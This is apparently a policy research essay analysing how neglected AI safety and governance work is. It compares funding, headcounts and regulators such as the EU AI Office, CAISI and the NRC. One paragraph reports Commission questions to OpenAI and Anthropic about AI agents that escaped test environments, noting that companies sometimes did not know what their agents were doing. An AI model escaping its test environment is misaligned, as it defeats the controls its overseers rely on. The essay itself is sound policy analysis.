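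He expects the public slogan to be "ban superintelligence". The Sanders bill already defines superintelligence, but regulators would have to decide when a system surpasses people in enough fields to break the law. Somebody who has spent six months on that question could be extremely useful in the week after a disaster, and would have much more to add than somebody who spent those months telling the public that AI is dangerous.

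The Nvidia scandal gives this argument some support. Congress was already considering several chip bills, including one to permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. As the scandal grew, lawmakers circulated revised text from four of those bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill, and House leaders of both parties backed adding chip restrictions. The bills' supporters hadn't caused the scandal, but they had text ready when it broke, much as Kingdon would have advised.

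As a rough calculation, suppose a policy researcher can write either for today's debate or for the next crisis, and a good draft would be worth ten times as much after a crisis as it is now. Writing for the crisis has the higher expected value if there is more than a 10% chance that it comes while the draft is still usable. If the draft would be worth a hundred times as much, the chance only has to be more than 1%.

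But a tenfold increase in willingness to act doesn't make every draft ten times as valuable. Law firms, think tanks and company lobbyists will produce drafts too, and legislators might prefer theirs. The crisis may also involve something nobody prepared for. Wiblin himself thinks some people should work on today's policy, partly to build relationships they will need later.

Both views seem right, but about different kinds of work. The events of the autumn probably reduced the value of general awareness-raising and increased the value of people who can draft a clause, brief a Republican committee member or check whether companies are keeping to the White House accord. A crowded subject can contain neglected work, as *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* argues.

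### Counting supporters

The 80,000 Hours crowdedness table treats 1,000 active supporters as one full-time worker. If that worker puts in 2,000 hours a year, each supporter contributes about two hours, or $100 at the table's rates. Someone who calls a senator's office a few times and goes to one public meeting would therefore count as an active supporter, but someone who only tells a pollster they are worried would not.

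Ignoring this distinction produces absurd scores. The US has roughly 270 million adults, so 73% is about 197 million people. Counting them all as active supporters gives AI risk a score of 1.4, compared with about 6 for McAleese's 1,100 staff. Since the lowest score counts, the poll would make the field look about 180 times as crowded as the headcount does. If 1% of the people who are very concerned gave two hours a year, there would be about a million active supporters and the score would be 6 again.

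The column also does not count opponents. A million people calling Congress to support safety rules would lower the score, but a million calling to oppose them would not change it, even though their opposition would make advocates' work much harder.

### Neglectedness, tractability or both

Where attention belongs in the formula depends on whether it replaces advocates or helps them. Suppose there are 500 governance staff, public pressure does the work of another 500, and returns are logarithmic, with k measuring how readily the problem yields. The total effort is then equivalent to 1,000 people, so one more person is worth k/1,000. An analyst can reach that answer in two ways, or get it wrong by combining them:

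| | Neglectedness | Tractability | Value of one more person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count staff only | 1/500 | k/2 | k/1,000 |
| Count staff and public pressure | 1/1,000 | k | k/1,000 |
| Count public pressure, then lower tractability for it as well | 1/1,000 | k/2 | k/2,000 |

The last row counts the same attention twice and halves the value of a new recruit. 80,000 Hours warns that the informal version of its framework can lead to double counting, and attention is easy to count twice because it can seem like both a resource and a reason for optimism.

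If doubling political attention doubles what any given number of staff can achieve, then doubling it when there are 500 staff raises the value of one more person from k/500 to 2k/500. Tractability doubles and neglectedness stays at 1/500. If the analyst also counts the new attention as 500 extra staff, she cuts neglectedness to 1/1,000, gets k/500 again and wrongly concludes that the value of one more person has not changed.

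It is usually safer to count only people and money when measuring neglectedness, and to treat political attention as part of tractability, where it can raise or lower the estimate. Supporters who make calls or knock on doors are an exception and belong in the neglectedness count, because they are doing some of the work.

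## What the totals are compared with

McAleese's figure of 1,100 people and the $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026 can look large or small depending on the reference pool, the quantity an analyst compares them with. People writing about AI risk use at least five reference pools.

| Reference pool | Question | Test before using it |
|---|---|---|
| Other causes | Where should a donor give next? | Could she really fund the alternative, and do both totals cover the same kinds of payer? |
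| The activity that creates the risk | Is safety work keeping pace? | Does a bigger activity require more safety work? |
| Past technical or social projects | How much has similar work taken? | Was the work really similar, and does the count cover the same jobs? |
| The amount needed to solve the problem | How much is missing? | Does anyone know what each extra amount would achieve? |
| Expected harm | Does spending match the size of the danger? | Has the analyst left importance out of the rest of the calculation? |

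### Other causes

80,000 Hours contrasts about $300 billion a year spent on global health with under $100 million spent on tackling factory farming, and calls factory farming over 1,000 times more neglected. At $1.85 billion, AI safety falls between them, since global health gets about 160 times as much and factory farming less than an eighteenth as much. A donor would therefore think AI safety was neglected when comparing it with global health, but crowded when comparing it with factory farming.

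The figures are old and cover different payers. The $300 billion must include government spending, whereas the $1.85 billion is almost entirely philanthropy. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a guide to back-of-the-envelope calculations with the framework, recommends using the same boundaries for importance and investment, which is good advice for reference pools too. Adding company and government spending to the AI total would make the comparison with global health fairer, but nobody has a reliable figure for either.

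### The activity that creates the risk

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it on data centres for AI. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' October guidance to $720–740 billion, while Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) forecasts close to $750 billion. The planned $725 billion is about 390 times what funders give to AI safety this year.

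The imbalance in staff looks similar. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guesses that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight and compares the money for safety roles to a rounding error.

A large ratio does not show that the next dollar for safety would do much good, because the companies' spending doesn't appear in the formula for marginal value, I × p'(R). Airlines spend far more on planes and fuel than anyone spends on investigating crashes, but that doesn't mean another investigator would prevent many crashes. If the four companies doubled their investment, the ratio would rise to about 780, but a safety lab that had run out of good experiments would still have none to run. The new data centres might make a catastrophe more likely, which would increase the importance of safety work, but that would have to be argued separately.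 *Against neglectedness* claims that even a shallow look at a cause is much better evidence than a rule of thumb like this.

The ratio can also improve for reasons unrelated to safety. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow went from positive $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion in a year and that its shares fell after its October results. If investors forced all four companies to halve their spending, safety work would look half as neglected even if nobody did more of it.

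Changes over time can also be ambiguous. The four companies spent $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Business Standard. That is an 83% rise, while giving to AI safety more than tripled between 2025 and 2026. Giving to safety therefore grew relative to the companies' spending, even though the quarterly gap in dollars was more than $90 billion wider than a year earlier.

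Capital spending is also a loose measure of the dangerous activity, because most data centres serve ordinary customers and some of Amazon's money builds warehouses. One AI developer's computing costs are a closer measure. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), though that figure includes the cost of running Claude, its AI model, for customers.

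The ratio itself matters in one case, when the speed of safety learning depends on safety's share of compute rather than on the amount. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes this in its model of a company that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers, starting from shares of 50%, 5% and 45%. If a company with 1,000 chips uses 50 for safety, then grows to 2,000 chips and still uses 50, safety's share falls from 5% to 2.5%. Under this assumption, its safety researchers learn more slowly even though they have as many chips as before.

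This assumption seems reasonable for researchers who must test every new model, since bigger models take more compute to test. It is less convincing for theorists who don't need to run models. Where it holds, it also matters where the extra chips come from. Raising safety's share to 10% with chips that were serving customers leaves five units of capability compute for each unit of safety compute. Taking the same chips from capability research leaves 4.5 and also delays more dangerous models.

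Gan's 5% is an assumption about a typical company, so it isn't evidence of what companies do now. He also cites two targets. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A company could miss either target and still be short of good safety projects.

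### Past projects

One commenter on McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* compared his 1,100 people with the UK's roughly 691,000 full-time equivalent green jobs in 2023. Someone replied that it was hard to choose a fair comparison, because the Apollo programme had about 400,000 people and the law of gravitation had one, Isaac Newton. The reply also listed some projects in between:

| Project | Approximate number of people |
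|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | 3,000 researchers |
| Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine | 2,000 researchers and 3,000 in manufacturing and logistics |
| ITER, an experimental fusion reactor | 5,000, including 2,000 engineers and scientists |
| CERN, the particle physics laboratory | 3,000 researchers on site and 15,000 collaborators elsewhere |

These figures came from ChatGPT with web search, so they are very rough. The person who posted them concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. Another commenter accepted that that number might be enough, but thought having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

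The largest and smallest totals are not very informative comparisons. Most green jobs involve work such as installing and running equipment, and most of Apollo's workers built hardware, but a count of alignment researchers includes no equivalent jobs. Newton's total of one leaves out Johannes Kepler, whose laws of planetary motion Newton used, and Tycho Brahe, whose observations Kepler used. Counting alignment researchers the same way would leave out every academic whose work helped indirectly.

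The Human Genome Project is a better comparison, but it ran from 1990 to 2003. If all 3,000 of its researchers had worked on it throughout, they would have put in 39,000 person-years, against roughly 1,500 to 3,200 so far for technical alignment. They surely didn't all stay for 13 years, so the true gap is smaller. The geneticists also knew what finishing would look like, whereas alignment researchers don't agree on what would count as a solution.

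Everything on the list is technical. A comparison for governance work would need a count of something like the diplomats, officials and campaigners behind an arms-control treaty.

### The amount needed

For some problems, the amount needed is easy to work out. If a country wants to inspect 200 factories a year and one inspector can visit 10, it needs 20 inspectors. If it has 12, it needs another eight.

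Nobody can calculate this shortfall for AI risk. An analyst who assumes that alignment needs as many people as the Human Genome Project will say the field has about 20% of what it needs, or 0.15% if she assumes it needs as many as Apollo. To find out how many people the field needs, she would have to know how much of the problem any given number of people would solve, which is the curve p(R). But if she knew the curve, she could get the value of one more person from its slope and wouldn't need to know the shortfall.

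A bigger shortfall can make the next person less valuable. Let N be the number of people a problem needs and R the number already working on it. If each person solves an equal share, one more person solves 1/N of the problem, so each person has a tenth of the effect on a problem that needs ten times as many people. If the share solved is instead k ln(R/N) plus a constant, one more person adds about k/R, which doesn't depend on N.

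*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) comes closest to calculating the right amount to spend. US agencies value an average American's life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of GDP per head. In his baseline, Jones assumes that the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%, that spending could eliminate at most half of it, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable risk. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year.

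Whether to spend anything depends roughly on a simple condition:

ξ × T × W > 1

Here ξ is the fraction of the avoidable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and W is the value of avoiding that risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero.

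Nobody has measured ξ, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with values from 0 to 0.99 and varied most of the other inputs as well. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the simulations it was best to spend at least 1%, but in 33% it was best to spend nothing. His calculation avoids the circularity only by assuming a range of values for ξ, the hardest input to estimate. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's caution that he can't say exactly what the right number is.

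Others have treated the result as a measured shortfall. In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), Impatient_Longtermist (2025) took Jones's range to be 1–8% of GDP, or $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. These figures seem to contain a mistake, since 8% would be about $2.3 trillion. The post compared the range with just over $100 million of AI safety spending in 2024 and concluded that the US should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. The same range would be about 160 to 810 times the $1.85 billion of giving expected in 2026.

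One commenter objected that charities recommended by GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, 2,000 times less than the $10 million Jones uses. A donor could accept that AI safety has a huge shortfall and still save more lives by buying mosquito nets. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but thought Jones was trying to persuade policymakers, who already use the $10 million figure. A reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* asked how much risk a dollar would remove. The value of ξ is an assumed answer to that question.

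The calculation seems more useful to governments than to donors. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis would have governments spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even without special concern for future generations. A finance ministry can ask whether a programme is worth more than it costs, but a donor with a fixed budget needs to compare it with other programmes.

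### Expected harm

According to Jones, the US gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At the same ratio, a 1% risk would justify spending about 13% of GDP, or 1.3% a year for ten years. For the US alone, 1.3% of GDP is about $390 billion a year, roughly 210 times what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. Jones warns that nobody has much reason to think the 4% was the right amount.

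Health researchers have made this kind of comparison for decades. Critics of the US National Institutes of Health say it spends too much on HIV and too little on migraine, given how much illness each causes. Millum (2022), in *Should health research funding be proportional to the burden of disease?*, points out that the critics rarely specify whose illness counts, or over what period. Tuberculosis causes 0.08% of the disease burden in rich countries but nearly 2% worldwide. Dementia caused 3.5% of deaths in 2016, but forecasters expect it to cause 7.1% in 2060, and research started now will mostly help future patients.

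Both choices matter more for AI because nearly all the expected harm lies in the future. When Jones counts one future generation as large as the present population, his baseline answer rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

Comparing spending with expected harm also brings importance into the neglectedness score. Suppose two problems each receive $100 million a year and are equally tractable, but A has ten times the expected harm of B:

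| | A | B | A relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual spending | $100 million | $100 million | same |
| Expected harm | 1,000 units | 100 units | 10 times |
| Spending per unit of harm | $100,000 | $1 million | one tenth |
| Next dollar, importance counted once | | | 10 times as good |
| Next dollar, importance counted twice | | | 100 times as good |

With equal spending, the next dollar does ten times as much good on A, only because A is ten times as important. But an analyst who measures spending per unit of harm will also call A ten times as neglected. If she then multiplies by importance, she counts importance twice and gets a hundredfold difference, because she has calculated I²/R instead of I/R, where I is importance and R is spending. On the 80,000 Hours scale, this mistake would increase A's lead from two points to four, turning a close call into a difference that the organisation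 would be reasonably confident about.

An analyst can use spending per unit of harm if she drops importance as a separate factor. Otherwise, she counts importance twice. *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* describes a similar mistake with tractability. If an analyst rates a field as less tractable because it is crowded, she shouldn't penalise it again for crowding. The article recommends asking how tractable each problem would be if nobody were working on it.

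Spending in proportion to harm isn't always the best allocation. A fixed budget does the most good when the last dollar spent on each problem does the same amount of good. If returns are logarithmic and k is the same for both problems, R should be proportional to I, so A should get $182 million of the combined $200 million and B $18 million. If returns follow a square-root curve, R should be proportional to I², and A should get $198 million. Millum's version of the proportional rule also applies only if the scientific opportunities are equal.

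### Common and separate pools

Comparing alignment and governance with the same pool can't change which looks more neglected. With McAleese's figures of 604 technical and 500 governance staff, governance looks more neglected whether we divide both by 400,000 Apollo workers or by 3,000 genome researchers.

Comparing each field with a different pool of workers can change which field looks more neglected. An analyst might naturally compare alignment with the researchers making AI more capable, and governance with the staff of regulators in other dangerous industries. Suppose there are 30,000 capability researchers and 5,000 regulatory staff, and that the alignment workforce is 2% the size of its pool while the governance workforce is 10% the size of its pool. Alignment then looks five times as neglected as governance. If the analyst includes more industries and counts 50,000 regulatory staff,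 the governance figure falls to 1%, and governance looks twice as neglected as alignment.

Alignment has about 1.2 times as many people as governance, so it looks more neglected whenever the pool it is compared with is more than about 1.2 times as large as governance's. Plausible pools can differ in size by a factor of ten or more, so the analyst's choice of pools, rather than the difference in headcount, will usually determine which field looks more neglected.

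Separate pools are still useful for judging whether each field can do its job. A company might have too few safety researchers to test its new models, while an agency has too few inspectors to check the results. But 2% of one pool and 10% of another are shares of different totals, so a donor can't use them to tell which shortage her money would do more to fix.

### Choosing a pool

The best rule is to compare a total with the real alternatives in the decision it informs. A donor choosing between alignment and governance should compare the funding each receives, in the same units, and judge importance and tractability separately. A company deciding how much compute to give its safety team should compare it with the compute for its own capability research, because it controls both. A government setting a total budget should start with expected harm, but it also needs to estimate how much of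 that harm the spending would prevent.

Comparisons with past projects are most useful for checking a plan. If someone proposes to solve alignment with 50 people, it is reasonable to ask why the Human Genome Project needed so many more. These comparisons don't help a graduate choose between becoming the 605th alignment researcher and the 501st person in governance.

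## Comparing AI oversight bodies with regulators of other hazardous industries

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has about 20 times as many staff as the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against the companies that make the most capable models. People who want stronger AI rules sometimes cite gaps like this as evidence that governments are neglecting the risks of AI. The comparison is about regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, budget, expertise, access and legal powers a public body has for overseeing an industry.

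| Body | Staff | Budget | Main powers over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | over 150 (around 2025) | £100 million to start with (2023) | None of its own; companies choose to let it test models |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | about 17 (2026, estimate) | $11 million (2026) | None of its own; companies choose to let it test models |
| EU AI Office | over 140 (2026) | €46.5 million (2025) | Can demand information and model access, fine companies and restrict sales |
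| NRC | 2,802 (2026) | $971 million (2026) | Licenses reactors and can shut them down |
| US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | about 45,000 (2024) | about $20 billion (2024) | Certifies aircraft and can ground them |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | about 19,000 (2024) | about $7 billion (2024) | Decides which medicines companies may sell |

The nuclear figures are for fiscal year 2026 and come from the NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*. The FAA and FDA figures give only a rough idea of scale and predate the federal job cuts of 2025.

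The numbers for the AI bodies are less reliable than the NRC's. The count for the UK institute comes from an undated opinion article in the European Business Review, which is clearly old because it put the AI Office at about 85 people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compares the AI Office's €46.5 million with the £100 million that the UK institute started with. The £100 million wasn't an annual budget, and the €46.5 million may not be one either.

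CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US measurement agency. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists a base budget of $11 million for CAISI, but gives staff numbers only for NIST's AI work as a whole, which has 86 FTEs and $57 million. If CAISI's share of the staff matches its share of the money, it has about 17 FTEs. A letter from members of Congress, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), puts CAISI's budget at $10 million.

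NIST asked Congress for another $16 million and 34 positions for CAISI in 2027, which would bring CAISI's budget to $27 million. *NIST Budget Update*, by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), gives the total as $28 million.

Before enforcement began in August 2026, the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In late July, Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Three days later, McNeil reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies (*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, 2026). These could be new recruits or largely the same people Stan had counted, so the AI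 Office may have from about 40 to 78 people overseeing advanced models.

### What all those people do

About 35,000 of the FAA's 45,000 staff direct air traffic or maintain the equipment for it, which nobody thinks an AI regulator needs to do. The FAA staff who most resemble AI evaluators are the 1,400 or so who certify aircraft designs, about 3% of the total. Similarly, many of the FDA's staff inspect food factories or regulate tobacco, and the centre that reviews most medicines has only about 6,000 people.

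The NRC also does a lot of routine work. It expects to handle 522 licence amendments and exemptions for existing reactors in 2027, and it has budgeted 40 FTEs for examining and licensing the people who operate them. In 2026, 574 FTEs provided corporate support, such as computing and recruitment, compared with 156 who worked on licensing new reactors.

The AI bodies also do a lot besides preventing catastrophes. According to the European Commission, one of the AI Office's six units promotes excellence in AI and robotics. The office also enforces rules on labelling deepfakes. NIST (2026) told its advisory committee that CAISI's official aims include helping American businesses adopt AI and tracking competition with China. An analyst who excludes air traffic controllers from the FAA's total should also exclude the AI Office staff who support robotics companies.

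### Adjusting for the industry

The size of the gap depends heavily on the denominator. The table below compares the NRC's budget with CAISI's, because CAISI's budget is annual, and the NRC's staff with the AI Office's, because the AI Office's staff numbers are better documented.

| Measure (2026) | NRC | AI body | NRC relative to AI body |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 2,802 | AI Office: 140 | 20 times |
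| Whole budget | $971 million | CAISI: $11 million | 88 times |
| Safety budget per $1,000 of industry revenue | $14 | CAISI: 11 cents | 130 times |
| Staff per reactor or leading AI company | 14.5 | AI Office: 4.4 | 3 times |
| Staff who judge new designs | 156 | AI Office: 40 | 4 times |

The revenue row uses the NRC's $502 million for reactor safety and leaves out its funding for other work, such as regulating medical isotopes. US reactors generate about 780 million megawatt-hours a year, which would bring in about $35 billion at an assumed $45 per megawatt-hour. The leading AI developers are assumed to earn $100 billion a year. If they earned $200 billion, the gap would double to 260 times, even though CAISI would have the same number of models to test. Revenue is therefore a poor guide to how many inspectors a regulator needs, though it is more useful for judging how much an industry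 could pay for its own oversight.

The fourth row divides the NRC's 1,380 FTEs for operating reactors by 95 reactors, and the AI Office's 40 safety staff by the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades on safety. This understates the gap between the two, because one company can run many reactors and the AI Office deals with many more than nine companies. A firm that ran 20 reactors would have the equivalent of 290 NRC staff overseeing it. If the AI Office's 40 safety staff had to cover 30 companies, there would be 1.3 for each, and the NRC would have 11 times as many per reactor.

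The last row is the closest match to the work of AI evaluators, who mostly judge new products. If the figure of 78 people for the AI Office is right, the NRC has only twice as many people doing comparable work.

The agencies can also be compared by how much work they put into each new design. In 2027 the NRC plans to devote $3.7 million and 15 FTEs to reviewing one small reactor design, and an average of $2.2 million and 7 FTEs to each of seven applications to build advanced reactors. NIST expects CAISI to publish eight evaluation reports on advanced models that year if Congress approves the funding increase, and four if it doesn't. The increase would pay for about 25 FTEs in the first year. Divided among the four additional reports, it comes to roughly $4 million and 6 FTEs each.

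So with its new funding, CAISI would spend about as much on each additional report as the NRC spends in a year on a reactor design. This is partly a coincidence, since CAISI's new staff would also do unpublished research and testing, and a reactor review can last several years. But it suggests that AI evaluators have more than a tiny fraction of the resources per model that the NRC has per reactor design. CAISI's bigger problem may be that it can study only a few models this closely.

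### What a headcount leaves out

A regulator with a hundred experts and no legal powers may learn less than one with ten experts and a right to see companies' records. The European Commission has had such powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, it can require documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, about 32 times the AI Office's reported budget.

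According to Agence Europe, the AI Office's director told members of the European Parliament that the Commission can also restrict a model's availability in Europe in extreme cases. But a company doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The NRC and FDA have much stronger powers, because they must approve a reactor before it starts up and a new medicine before it goes on sale.

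In late August, within a month of gaining its new powers, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered security, independent testing and how companies monitor their models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. So from the start, the AI Office's staff had to divide their time between dangerous capabilities and copyright.

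On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. Virkkunen said companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. More staff could have compared the reports and asked these questions sooner, but they still wouldn't have received reports of incidents the companies had missed.

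The UK institute, by contrast, has good access to models but no power to compel it. It has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of DSIT, its parent department. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. Voluntary access works as long as companies want to cooperate. A company that expected an embarrassing result could delay access until after the release, and the institute couldn't fine it.

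### Pay, fees and outside inspectors

The UK institute has recruited people from OpenAI and Google. According to Transformer, the AI Office has found hiring harder because of low pay, slow procedures and pressure to employ people from many member states. CAISI's budget request offers most of its new scientists and engineers between about $144,000 and $169,000 a year. That is a good salary by government standards, but some of the people CAISI wants to hire could earn several times as much at an AI company. CAISI could therefore receive funding from Congress for all 34 positions and still lack the expertise it needs.

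Fees from industry can make a large regulator cheap for taxpayers. The NRC expected to recover $819 million of its $971 million budget for 2026 from fees, and the FDA gets nearly half its money from the companies it regulates. CAISI depends on Congress for its funding. *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* (Kroet, 2024) reported that the European Commission originally planned to fund the AI Office by moving money from another EU programme. If leading AI developers earned $100 billion a year, a fee of 0.03% would cover the $27 million that NIST wants for CAISI. But fees don't guarantee that a regulator's budget will grow, since Congress still decides how much the NRC can spend.

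Outside inspectors can add oversight capacity without being government employees. The AI Act requires companies to have external experts test very capable models. An Illinois law will require audits of AI developers from 2028. If outside auditors audited ten companies, and each audit took six people working full-time for a year, Illinois would gain the equivalent of 60 full-time inspectors. It would still need a few skilled officials of its own to recognize a bad audit.

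The FAA lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of its certification work, and it did so for Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators later found that key FAA officials hadn't understood the flight-control software that caused the crashes. An AI auditor whose income depends on the developer would have a similar incentive to overlook problems. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* also warns that few independent evaluators exist, so there may not be enough auditors in any case.

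### Does the gap show that AI oversight is under-resourced?

The argument from the comparison runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI is about as hazardous as nuclear power, aviation or medicines.
2. Overseeing it is about as big a task.
3. The regulators of those industries are about the right size.
4. AI oversight bodies are far smaller, so they are under-resourced.

Contaminated medicines and plane crashes have killed many people, whereas an AI catastrophe is a prediction, so a sceptic might reject the first premise. But a regulator can reasonably prepare for something unprecedented. Nuclear regulation is also largely about accidents that haven't happened. Operators of US nuclear plants must be able to defend them against a set of attacks that the NRC calls hypothetical, and hardly anyone thinks the NRC should wait for a successful attack before requiring this. The nuclear example doesn't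 show that the AI risk is equally large, and someone who thinks it is a hundred times smaller should want a much smaller regulator.

The second premise seems weaker than the first, because the tasks differ so much. NRC inspectors have to visit ageing plants in person for decades, while evaluators can test a model from an office and reuse their tests on the next one. But an AI company can release several new models a year, and millions of people can use them in ways nobody tested. The best response is to compare only the staff who do similar work. This makes the premise defensible, but it reduces the gap from a factor of 20 to a factor of between two and four.

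The third premise, that the NRC is the right size, may not hold, because a regulator's size reflects lobbying, past disasters and election results as well as safety. The NRC's request for 2027 would leave it with 18% fewer FTEs than in 2018. Measured against the NRC, AI oversight would then look less under-resourced even if nothing about AI oversight had changed. A defender can answer that the gap is too big for this to matter, since the NRC would still have 10 times as many staff as the AI Office if half of its people were unnecessary. This is true of total staff, but halving the 156 people who license new reactors would leave 78, the same as the higher estimate for the AI Office.

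The comparison is therefore some evidence that AI oversight is understaffed, but much weaker evidence than the headline ratio suggests. Evidence about the oversight bodies' own work is better. According to Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain concluded that the AI Office's planned staff and budget looked inadequate for enforcing the Act, and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That is two to four times the present number. In the US, the prospect of only four published evaluations a year is stronger evidence of a shortage than a comparison with the size of the NRC.

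Even if there is a real shortage, more staff might not fix it. If a company refused to let CAISI test a model, doubling CAISI's team wouldn't give it access. President Trump has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models, so CAISI is unlikely to get powers like the NRC's soon.

### What a donor can do about it

A donor can't simply pay for another 40 inspectors at the AI Office, but she can pay people to argue for a bigger budget, train possible recruits or advise the officials already there. A shortage of state capacity makes this work more valuable only if the work helps remove the cause of the shortage.

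When an oversight body is short of money, advocacy can have a lot of leverage. Suppose a $500,000 campaign raises the chance that Congress approves CAISI's extra $16 million from 50% to 55%. The campaign adds $800,000 to CAISI's expected budget for one year, or $4 million if the increase lasts five years. If it raises the chance by only one percentage point, it adds $160,000 for one year. The administration has already requested the increase, so a campaign may make little difference. A larger increase is probably harder to win, and arguing for one is therefore a better use of an advocate's time. IFP, a think tank, argues that the US could close CAISI's funding gap for about the price of one fighter jet, and suggests that the Commerce Department could find some of the money without waiting for Congress.

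Training helps if an agency can't find qualified applicants for its vacancies, but much less if qualified people apply, wait months for an answer and take better-paid jobs elsewhere. A donor who trained ten evaluators for the AI Office might see most of them join AI companies. IFP also proposes a foundation linked to NIST that could pay for recruitment and training programmes. This would give donors a more direct way to help, but Congress would have to create the foundation.

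A staff shortage can make outside advice more or less useful. If nobody at the AI Office understands a new kind of agent, a researcher who can explain it in an afternoon could save the staff weeks of work. But if officials already have more reports than they can read, another won't help. The office also has a panel of 60 independent experts to consult, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A donor might do more good by paying for an experienced engineer to work inside an agency for a year, where the rules allow.

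Donors have a clearer opportunity with independent evaluators. Europe already requires outside testing, Illinois will soon require audits, and a new evaluation group can hire without waiting for a civil service vacancy. A grant could let the group develop its methods and turn down clients who want a lenient evaluation. Once companies have to buy these services, though, their fees may pay for most of the work, so donors can probably help most before 2028.

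## How the choices change the ranking of technical and governance work

An independent evaluation group could count as technical work or as governance, and that choice alone can change which field looks more neglected. The table below compares this choice with the others. Most of the staff figures come from McAleese's 2025 count, and the money figures are based mainly on Manifund's list of 2025 giving. Governance looks more neglected when the ratio is above 1.

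| Choice | Technical | Governance | Technical ÷ governance | Looks more neglected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTEs at named organisations | 604 | 500 | 1.2 | Governance |
| The same, with METR and Apollo Research in governance | 554 | 550 | 1.0 | Neither |
| Person-years since 2010 | 2,710 | 2,380 | 1.1 | Governance, slightly |
| Projected FTEs in 2030 | 1,570 | 1,860 | 0.8 | Technical |
| Philanthropic money | $238 million | $107 million | 2.2 | Governance |
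| Money including company safety teams | no sound figure | no sound figure | probably above 2.2 | Probably governance |
| FTEs with newer figures for public bodies, UK institute in technical | 704 | 590 | 1.2 | Governance |
| The same, UK institute in governance | 554 | 740 | 0.7 | Technical |
| Political attention | no sound figure | no sound figure | none | Unknown |
| Share of a benchmark | 20% of the Human Genome Project's researchers | 25–49% of the recommended EU supervisors | benchmarks differ | No valid comparison |
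| Technical staff and advocates | 604 worldwide | 56 in the US | scopes differ | No valid comparison |

The money ratio could be from 1.2 to 5.5, depending on how much several funders gave to governance. The person-years are calculated as if every organisation had always had its present staff, and other assumptions give ratios from 0.8 to 2.8. The 2030 projection uses annual growth rates of 21% for technical work and 30% for governance.

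McAleese counted 50 people each at the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office. The rows on public bodies use 150 and 140 instead. The UK institute tests models, so its staff could count as either technical or governance. Moving them from technical to governance turns a 19% lead in technical staff into a 34% lead in governance staff. Neither row includes congressional advisers or most agency officials, whom nobody has counted.

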